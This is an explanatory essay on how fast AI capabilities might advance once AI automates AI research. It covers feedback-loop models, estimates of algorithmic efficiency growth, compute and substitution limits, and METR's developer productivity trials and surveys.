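# How fast AI would advance once it does AI research: software feedback, compute limits and retraining time

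## What takeoff speed is and what an estimate of it needs

Takeoff speed is how quickly the capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) rise once AI systems do a large share of AI research. The companies that build the most advanced systems already use them this way. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI now writes most of the code inside those companies, which it did not do a year earlier. Better AI should speed up research, which should in turn produce better AI. People who estimate takeoff speed are trying to work out whether this feedback would speed up progress modestly, speed it up a lot, or keep speeding it up until something stops it.

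Takeoff speed is separate from the date at which takeoff begins. Suppose Ann expects full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do every research task that people now do, in 2028, and expects progress to run at three times its present pace from then on. Ben doesn't expect full automation until 2035, but he expects progress to run at thirty times its present pace after that. Ann would then expect AI to be thirty years of present-day progress past full automation in 2038, while Ben would expect this in 2036. Although Ann has the shorter timeline, Ben expects the faster takeoff, so which of them expects more advanced AI in a given year depends on the year.

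Chan and colleagues make claims about both when AI will automate research and how fast progress will then become. They write that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. They also calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, so that a year of today's progress would take about five weeks. That holds only if research stays as productive as they estimate from past data and no other bottleneck appears. The date is based on trends in what AI systems can do, while the speed is based on how much research past improvements took.

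Full automation depends on cost as well as ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) requires that AI match human researchers at equal cost. It also notes that firms might keep employing people after that because of regulation or slow adoption.

A speed-up is the pace of AI progress divided by a stated earlier pace, so a speed-up of 3 means three years of progress at the earlier pace happen in one year. The figure depends on which earlier pace is used. If progress in 2026 is twice as fast as in 2023, a speed-up of 6 over 2023 is the same forecast as a speed-up of 3 over 2026. The figure also depends on whether it covers all AI progress or only software. If software and hardware each supply half of the progress, and software progress becomes three times as fast while hardware progress stays at the same pace, AI progress as a whole becomes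 only twice as fast.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, currently a large language model or something built around one. The developer first trains a neural network to predict text, word by word, on an enormous collection of writing, then trains it further to be a useful assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training on those judgements makes helpful answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, the model makes many attempts and learns from those that succeed. Finally, the developer adds "scaffolding", ordinary software around the model that lets it do things like use a web browser or work through a long task in steps.

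Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, trace the progress of such models to two sources. The first is more computing power ("compute") and more data. GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent. The second is better software, which here means everything other than the hardware, including the network design, training method, choice of data and scaffolding.

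Two quantities make these sources comparable. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute that a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, measured by the compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer with ten times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. This measure fits some improvements badly, because it is hard to say how much extra compute a new ability is worth. Eth and Davidson note that the biggest software advances in the use of language models have tended to look like new abilities rather than old abilities achieved with less compute.

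Compute has three uses in this work, and each can limit progress differently. Training compute goes into the final model. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, mostly by training models that nobody outside the company will use. Inference compute runs finished models, either for customers or as AI researchers inside the company. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and that experiments, broadly defined, took the other 90%. They found no data on how much inference compute companies devote to research, which is a serious gap because that amount limits how many AI researchers a company can run. With a fixed stock of chips, the uses also compete, so running more AI researchers leaves less compute for their experiments.

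### The loop from research to capability and back

A feedback loop drives takeoff. Human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute make up research effort, which improves algorithms. Better algorithms, combined with training compute and data, produce a more capable model. That model then does AI research, which adds to research effort.

How much of an initial gain feeds back depends on every link in the loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%, and multiply the elasticities along the loop. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate at which algorithms improve by 0.8%. A 1% gain in efficiency then raises that rate by 0.4%. One weak link can make the whole loop weak even if the others are strong. Past discoveries also affect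 later ones directly, by opening up new ideas or using up the easy ones, which creates a second, shorter loop. Progress accelerates without outside inputs only if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of improvement by more than 1% through the two loops combined.

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that might weaken the loop: research that gets harder as the easy ideas run out, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time. The main example of the last friction is training runs, which can take three months or more.

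Besides this software loop, there is a slower one that runs through money and hardware. More capable AI earns companies more revenue, which they spend on chips for training, experiments and inference. AI may also help to design better chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the revenue part of this loop is clearly already operating within individual firms. It can raise capability without better algorithms, because a company with more money can train a bigger model using existing methods. But while a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. A forecaster who thinks the software loop is strong can therefore expect a takeoff within months, while one who relies entirely on hardware will usually expect it to take years.

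Checking whether any of this is happening requires a measure of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single score per model. A single benchmark works poorly for tracking progress over several years, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI in their calculations but warn that it has flaws, as does the main alternative, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. The loop needs only the capability to do AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. A broad index might understate or blur such a change.

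### Faster progress, self-sustaining acceleration and an "intelligence explosion"

Discussions of takeoff speed involve three claims, each stronger than the last: that AI makes AI research go faster, that progress then keeps getting faster without outside help, and that this amounts to an "intelligence explosion". People often use evidence for the first claim to support the third.

If AI assistants triple the pace of software progress and it stays tripled, progress is much faster but doesn't accelerate after the initial jump, and the gain may shrink if ideas become harder to find. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the growth rate to rise as algorithms improve, without growth in outside inputs such as chips or human researchers. In September 2026, when AI help with research was already routine, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loops were weaker than self-sustaining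 acceleration requires, though they found signs that the loops were getting stronger. Even a company that handed all its research to AI could see progress slow down if each improvement required enough more effort than the last.

"Intelligence explosion" has no agreed meaning. Chan and colleagues use it to mean that years of advances are compressed into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Eth and Davidson use it for very rapid and accelerating progress that ends in significantly superhuman AI, and call it a *software* intelligence explosion when this happens on a fixed stock of hardware. The same events can meet one definition and not another. If a huge AI workforce made progress thirty times faster overnight, and the pace then slowly declined, years of advances would fit into months, but there would be no self-sustaining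 acceleration, let alone an approach to infinity.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses differential equations to show that some processes that accelerate forever reach infinity in finite time and others do not. Doubling times show the same thing. Suppose capability doubles in 12 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The times add up to 120 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Now suppose the doublings take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, with the *n*th taking 12/*n* months. This process also accelerates forever, but the total time grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite. The first process is slower to begin with. Its first ten doublings take about 78 months, against 35 for the second, and it draws ahead only after more than 12,000 doublings, far more than is physically possible. Ord doubts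 that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, since some limit would intervene first. For most practical purposes, it is therefore more useful to know how large the speed-up becomes and how long it lasts than whether capability would reach infinity in finite time.

### From analogies to models

The argument about takeoff began long before there was anything to measure. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected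 a fast, local rise in capability, over weeks or hours. Hanson cited Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help it build better tools, and showed the public the mouse and hypertext in 1968. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and never became dominant. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. When the two debated again in 2011, Yudkowsky pointed to humans, who outcompeted every other species even though their brains differ little in design from those of chimpanzees. Neither man could show that AI would follow the precedent he had chosen.

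*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected a gradual takeoff, like the Industrial Revolution. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the gradual view testable by predicting that the world economy would double over some four-year interval before it doubled over any one-year interval. He reasoned that a worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build and nearly as useful, so weaker systems should transform the world first, but more slowly, partly by improving themselves. Tom Davidson then put numbers on the inputs in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them, and estimated it from effective compute. Ord traces equations for an intelligence explosion back to 1985, but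 a model whose inputs correspond to measurable quantities lets people who disagree find out which input they disagree about.

### The steps of an estimate

Estimating takeoff speed means starting with the current pace of software progress, working out how AI labour would change it, and then allowing for anything that slows the feedback loop or adds to it from outside.

| Step | Quantity it supplies |
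|---|---|
| Measure today's software progress | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, as a multiple per year or a doubling time |
| Work out how much research effort AI adds | Research effort with AI divided by research effort without it |
| Test for diminishing returns | Returns to research (*r*): how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles |
| Allow for limited compute | Elasticity of substitution (σ): how easily researchers can replace experiment compute; below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps what more researchers can achieve |
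| Allow for retraining and data | The time that one trip round the loop takes, including training a new model from scratch |
| Add hardware growth | Yearly growth in compute, and the delay before AI can raise it |
| Combine the parts | The speed-up in each period after automation, with a range |
| Check against measurement | The speed-up so far, for instance in ECI points per year |

An error early in this sequence carries through to the later steps. Cunningham and colleagues assume steady growth and calculate the returns to research, *r*, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Their listed estimates of efficiency growth include a threefold yearly gain for pretraining, the initial text-prediction stage, and a tenfold yearly gain for the whole training process. A tenfold gain amounts to about twice as many doublings per year as a threefold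 gain. Two people who agree on how fast research effort has grown but use these different figures will therefore get values of *r* that differ by a factor of about two, and one may conclude that progress would accelerate by itself while the other expects it to fade.

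## Measuring how fast AI software improves today

Researchers estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of capability and comparing how much training compute developers needed to reach it in different years. If one model reached a certain test score with 1,000 units of compute, and a model released two years later reached it with 40, the requirement fell 25-fold, or fivefold a year. The calculation needs each model's release date, capability and training compute, and only the release date is easy to get.

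Researchers turn such data into a yearly rate in two main ways. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), calls the simpler one "lines on a graph". Researchers plot compute against release date for all the models within a narrow band of capability, and the slope gives the rate. The other way is to assume a formula for how capability depends on compute and release date, then fit it to all the models at once. The first method requires fewer assumptions, but few models fall within any one band, so a line may run through only a handful of points. The second uses more of the data, but gives a wrong answer if the formula is wrong.

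*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale to compare capability across many years. It uses the method behind the ECI. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen so that predicted scores match 1,324 real ones as closely as possible. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both. On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A single capability number doesn't show specialisation. For example, Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on a programming benchmark, and several of them fell short on one that uses images.

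### When the compute figures are guesses

Leading developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that outside estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain. Ho's essay for Epoch AI shows how comparing two models can mislead. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with apparently about a fifth of the compute. Treating that gap as a month of software progress would imply a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, per year, which is implausible. Ho doubts that the gap reflects software progress at all.

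Comparing models released close together makes this kind of error much worse. If the ratio between two models' compute is wrong by a factor of *k*, and their release dates are *t* years apart, the yearly rate is wrong by a factor of *k*^(1/*t*). A twofold error multiplies the rate by 4,096 when the models are a month apart, but only by 1.12 when they are six years apart. Long series are therefore much less sensitive to this error, but forecasters can learn little from them about whether progress has sped up recently, which is what they most want to know.

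Figures for post-training, the stages that come after a model has learned to predict text, are even scarcer, and Ho thinks there is too little public data to work out a trend. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also makes progress harder to measure. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. This is a gain of more than thirtyfold only if the compute used to train BERT is left out. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it doesn't by itself let a developer reach a capability that no model has yet.

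Even with better compute figures, statistical estimates would usually rest on the clearly false assumption that all developers have equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly distort the results, and Ho accepts that progress might be as much as nine times slower than one of his own papers estimated. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, so gains on tests may overstate gains elsewhere.

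### The estimates and why they differ

The usual historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3x a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, and the data end before developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

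*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the growth of algorithmic efficiency from AI time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The paper treats the growth rate of the time horizon as *γ* × (growth rate of training compute + growth rate of algorithmic efficiency), where *γ* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when compute rises by 1%. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker looked at how time horizon varies with compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but use the same algorithms. Given *γ*, dividing the growth rate of the time horizon by *γ* and subtracting the growth rate of compute gives the growth rate of efficiency. They estimated that efficiency grows about 3.5x a year. Cunningham and colleagues treat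 this as an estimate for the whole training process, while Ho lists it at 3x and as mostly pretraining. Time horizons do reflect post-training, but there is so little data on post-training compute that it is hard to say how much of post-training's contribution the estimate captures.

Ho and colleagues' main method, which uses a benchmark scale, gives about 6x a year. Two other methods in the same paper give 10x and 20x, so the choice of method alone can change the answer more than threefold. Aaron Scher of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drew lines on a graph and got a median of 16x, and his overall guess was 20x.

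| Source | What it covers | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | Statistical model of text prediction | 3x | 1.5–64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, some post-training | Time horizon and compute | 3.5x | 2–40x |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, some post-training | Combined benchmark scale | 6x | 2–50x |
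| Ho's essay for Epoch AI | All training | Judgement, after reviewing the other estimates | 10x | 2–50x |
| Scher | Mostly pretraining, for capabilities already reached | Lines on a graph | 16x (median), 20x (overall guess) | 2–200x |

The ranges come from Ho's review and aren't strictly comparable. The first two are 95% intervals, the last two are 80% intervals, and the benchmark scale's range covers different model families.

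The estimates disagree partly because they cover different kinds of training. An estimate for pretraining leaves out the shift to reasoning models, which Ho puts at roughly a tenfold gain on some benchmarks. Anthropic has informally suggested 3x a year for post-training, without giving its reasoning. Multiplied by 3x for pretraining, that would make 9x, close to Ho's figure for all training. The estimates also differ because catching up is not the same as advancing the frontier. Scher's method measures how little compute later developers need to reach a level others have already reached, which they can do partly by learning from the earlier models' outputs. AI that is trying to build something better than every existing model can't rely on those outputs to the same extent, so the catch-up figures probably overstate the rate that matters for takeoff.

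A few rougher checks also suggest a gain of several times a year. Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that used about the same training compute and scored much higher on a test of general knowledge, and gets 2–5x a year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about 4x in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The same article cites a study that got about 3x from the falling price of using AI models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. These estimates are too imprecise to choose between 3x and 10x. 3x is a reasonable figure for pretraining in the past and 10x is a reasonable guess for all training now, so it makes sense to test a forecast with both.

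### Algorithms that pay off only in large models

All these estimates treat algorithmic efficiency as one multiplier that applies to small and large models alike. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Most of the innovations each saved less than half the compute. Together they made the modern design 7.9 times as efficient as the older one, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Even with generous allowances for innovations they didn't test, such as better data, the total gain was less than 100-fold, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

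Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain appears only at larger scale. They compared the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, a leading earlier design. For both, prediction error above an unavoidable minimum falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The Transformer's advantage, measured as the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. In the experiments, this advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage.

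The other large gain came from correcting how developers divide compute between a bigger network and more training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most extra compute for bigger networks. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues used a model called Chinchilla to show that network size and data should grow together. The earlier split wasted more compute as models grew, and by 2023 correcting it gave a 3.7-fold gain. Including smaller innovations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold, and the two large gains account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

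Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result for pretraining as 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier. The small-scale figure corresponds to a 100-fold gain over eleven years. A 2026 revision of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues gives 2.1x for the frontier.

Some algorithms help only large models, for fairly ordinary reasons. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article for Epoch AI, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, which weren't short of memory, so it seemed to do little. It became important once models were big enough to run short of memory. Ho suggests that training a model to reason, or to respond to human feedback, would similarly have done little for GPT-2.

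Josephson and his colleagues sorted innovations into those that help at every scale and those that need a lot of compute. Three of the first kind, tested on a model with 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold. Josephson credits the second kind, mainly the Transformer and its derivatives, with perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are better evidence that the gain changes with scale, because Josephson's team tested only one model size and took much of its classification from published work.

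The largest Transformer in the experiments had only about 29 million parameters, and the estimate extrapolates the trend across several orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for changes in the exponents, using historical data, and found them negligible. But compute rose over time in those years, so historical data may not be able to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. Cunningham and colleagues consider the case for scale dependence conclusive, but Ho doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper. The size of the effect at today's frontier is still mostly extrapolation.

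Scale dependence also means that measured progress depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers stopped inventing algorithms and just trained ever larger Transformers of one modern type, efficiency would still appear to grow by about 63% a year measured against an LSTM, but not at all measured against an ordinary Transformer. A historical rate can therefore include years in which researchers discovered little and companies simply bought more chips.

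### What happens if training compute stops growing

In the usual model, capability depends on *A* × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute, so better algorithms can raise capability without limit even if *T* is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further does nothing until the developer gets more compute. In that case, automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms that nobody had enough compute to benefit from.

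However, past algorithms may have favoured large models because developers expected to train them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers could look for such methods, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many there are. Ho suspects they are hard to find, since otherwise people would probably have found more by now.

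Better data may be another way around the limit. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has argued that most so-called algorithmic progress comes from data, including careful filtering and text that models generate for training. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test changes in data, and their study stops at 2023. More recently, GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, which is about a year of frontier progress. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model. This result is hard to explain if software gains come only from larger training runs, but it doesn't show how long such gains could continue, since GPT-5 was itself a very large model by historical standards.

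### How well small experiments carry over

Tom Davidson argues that even if an algorithm helps only in large models, researchers may be able to identify it by extrapolating from smaller experiments. He notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on hundreds of Nvidia H100 chips is small compared with the training of GPT-4, but it uses far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago.

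Gundlach and colleagues offer some support to Davidson with their experiments, although they emphasise how easily a small test can miss a good algorithm. Their final experiments took three days on eight chips of an already old type, which was enough to show that the Transformer improves faster with compute than the LSTM does. A researcher who trains models at several small sizes and compares the slopes can therefore find some algorithms that will do well at scale, including ones whose advantage is modest at the sizes tested. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won. Choosing among thousands of untried ideas is harder, and Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

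Chan and colleagues think the question is still open. They note that some extrapolations from very small models already work and further research could improve them, but that researchers may learn less and less from small experiments as frontier models grow. The answer affects how much compute researchers need for experiments, which is a separate limit on takeoff speed. Even if small experiments are enough to find the right algorithms, developers still have to do a large training run to benefit from any algorithm that needs one.

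### Splitting progress between software and compute

The yearly gain in efficiency determines how much of total progress comes from software, and so how much a faster software sector would speed up the whole. Suppose training compute grows 5x a year, the upper end of the 4–5x that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the period since 2010, and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x. Effective compute then grows 15x a year. Because the two gains multiply, their logarithms add, and software's share of the growth is

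software share = ln(efficiency gain) / [ln(efficiency gain) + ln(compute gain)].

Here that is ln 3 / ln 15, or about 41%. If software progress becomes *s* times as fast and compute keeps growing as before, then

total speed-up = 1 + software share × (*s* − 1).

Making software progress five times as fast therefore makes total progress about 2.6 times as fast. Multiplying out the gains gives the same result. If software improved threefold five times in one year, it would improve 3⁵, or 243-fold. Multiplied by the 5x from compute, the total is 1,215-fold, which would previously have taken about 2.6 years.

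If efficiency instead grows 10x a year, effective compute grows 50x a year and software supplies about 59% of the logarithmic growth. The same fivefold acceleration of software would then make total progress about 3.4 times as fast, and effective compute would grow 500,000-fold in a year. Because the baseline is also faster, the absolute difference in growth between the two cases is larger than the difference between their speed-ups.

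| | Efficiency grows 3x a year | Efficiency grows 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | 15x | 50x |
| Software's share of logarithmic growth | 41% | 59% |
| Total speed-up if software goes five times as fast | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Pace if compute stops growing and software continues unchanged | 41% of the old pace | 59% of the old pace |
| Software speed-up needed to make up for the lost compute growth | 2.5 | 1.7 |

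The last two rows assume that software gains don't depend on growing compute. If half of the logarithmic growth behind the 3x figure instead comes from using existing algorithms in larger models, new research supplies only about 20% of total progress. Making research five times as fast would then make total progress 1.8 times as fast, rather than 2.6 times. If compute stopped growing, progress would fall to about 20% of its old pace, and research would have to go about five times as fast to restore that pace.

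## Working out how much research effort AI adds

Of all the links in the feedback loop, forecasters are least sure how much research effort AI adds. In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the effect of better AI models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model.

Most of the evidence is about single tasks. A researcher might write a piece of code ten times as fast with AI, but her lab's research speeds up by much less, because coding is only part of her job and the lab has no more compute for experiments. Some of the extra code will also be worth little.

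### The limit when AI does only part of the work

Suppose a project takes a team 100 days, with 50 spent on coding and 50 on everything else, such as choosing questions and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding instant, the project takes 50 days, so the team finishes two projects in the time it used to need for one. Better coding AI can't help any further. More generally, if AI does a share *f* of the work *g* times as fast and people do the rest at the old pace, the time needed falls from 1 to (1 − *f*) + *f*/*g*, so

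speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*g*].

As *g* grows, *f*/*g* approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*). This limit is 2 if AI does 50% of the work, 10 if it does 90%, and 100 if it does 99%. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the limit, as does automating the first 50%, so a forecast of very fast progress depends mostly on whether AI can do the last few tasks.

The share *f* is a share of the working time that tasks took before AI, which can be very different from the share of output that AI now produces. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort.

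A research speed-up also has to allow for the time people spend prompting AI, waiting for it and checking its output, as METR (2026) points out. METR also warns that doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, since the remaining failures may be more complex and take people longer to fix. People need to check the output because, according to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests. If checking takes a tenth of the time a task used to take, *g* can't exceed 10, and automating 90% of the work gives a speed-up of at most 5.3.

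The limit of 1/(1 − *f*) already assumes that people move all the time they save to the tasks AI can't do. A laboratory can exceed it only by changing the mix of work behind each advance. For example, when coding is cheap, researchers might test twenty ideas crudely instead of thinking hard about which two to test. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between different kinds of research work. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses a standard formula from economics for a researcher who divides time in the most productive way:

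speed-up = [*f* × *g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − *f*)]^(1/(σ − 1)).

If σ is 0, every advance needs the different kinds of work in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If σ is between 0 and 1, the speed-up still has a limit, but the limit rises to (1/(1 − *f*))^(1/(1 − σ)). If σ is 1, the speed-up is *g*^*f*, which has no limit.

| Share of work AI can do | σ | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
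|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 90% | 0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 6.8 | 100 |
| 90% | 1 | 7.9 | No limit |

The value of σ makes a modest difference while AI is only ten times as fast as people, but it can change the estimate tenfold or more once AI labour is nearly free. Two forecasters may therefore agree about the present speed-up and still disagree greatly about what happens when AI can do 90% of the work.

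### What the developer trials measured

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up a task is to choose at random when people may use it. METR did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they intended to do, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one, and the developers recorded how long the tasks took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have changed so much since that the slowdown is mainly of historical interest, but the developers' mistake is still a reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity.

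In February 2026, METR (2026) published the results of a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These central estimates correspond to working about 1.22 times and 1.04 times as fast with AI.

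METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

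A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, fills in the missing tasks and developers with deliberately high values, which raises the overall speed-up from about 6% to about 20%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models speed developers up materially, though the trial can't show by how much. As AI improves, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without it, so a trial of this design will miss more of the gain.

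### Why self-reported productivity misleads

Surveys avoid this problem, but they ask people to imagine how much they would have done without AI. In a survey of technical staff by METR (2026), respondents put the value of their work in March 2026 at twice what it would have been without AI, up from 1.3 times in March 2025. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong earlier estimates had been.

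Speed-ups on individual tasks can overstate how much research effort AI adds, because people use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken her 20 hours by hand. She might truthfully report a twentyfold speed-up, but she would never have spent 20 hours on it. If the dashboard is worth only as much as two hours of her ordinary work, she has gained one hour rather than 19. A comment under a Redwood Research post similarly objects to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs", because having AI changes which work a company does.

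Surveys inside AI companies have further problems. METR's (2026) review of an Anthropic risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. In March 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic staff was that AI had raised their output fourfold. The next month, the company estimated that its overall progress had accelerated by "well short of" a doubling. By October the staff's estimates had reached twelvefold, which METR treated as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes surveying people who understand exactly what each measure of productivity means, ideally through a third party.

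### From more code to more research effort

Kwa starts instead from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. To estimate how much more research value each person produced, Kwa makes the cautious assumption that AI helped only with coding, and also assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on it. If σ is 1, the research value per person rose by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

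This answer barely depends on σ, because the amount of code already reflects how researchers reallocated their time. If σ is 0.5, other work becomes the bottleneck and researchers cut coding to 17% of their time. To produce eight times as much code, they then need AI to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. If σ is 2, they spend 83% of their time coding, and each hour needs to be only 4.8 times as productive. The overall gain is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second.

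The close agreement is partly luck, since the effect of σ almost cancels out when code output rises about 7.4-fold. Kwa also argues that σ can't be 0, because researchers who needed code and other work in fixed proportions would at most have doubled their code output. This assumes that they write only code they have a use for, as a reader of Kwa's note suggested.

The share of time once spent on coding affects the gain more than σ does. With σ = 1, the same calculation gives a gain of only 1.9 if that share was 30%, and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable.

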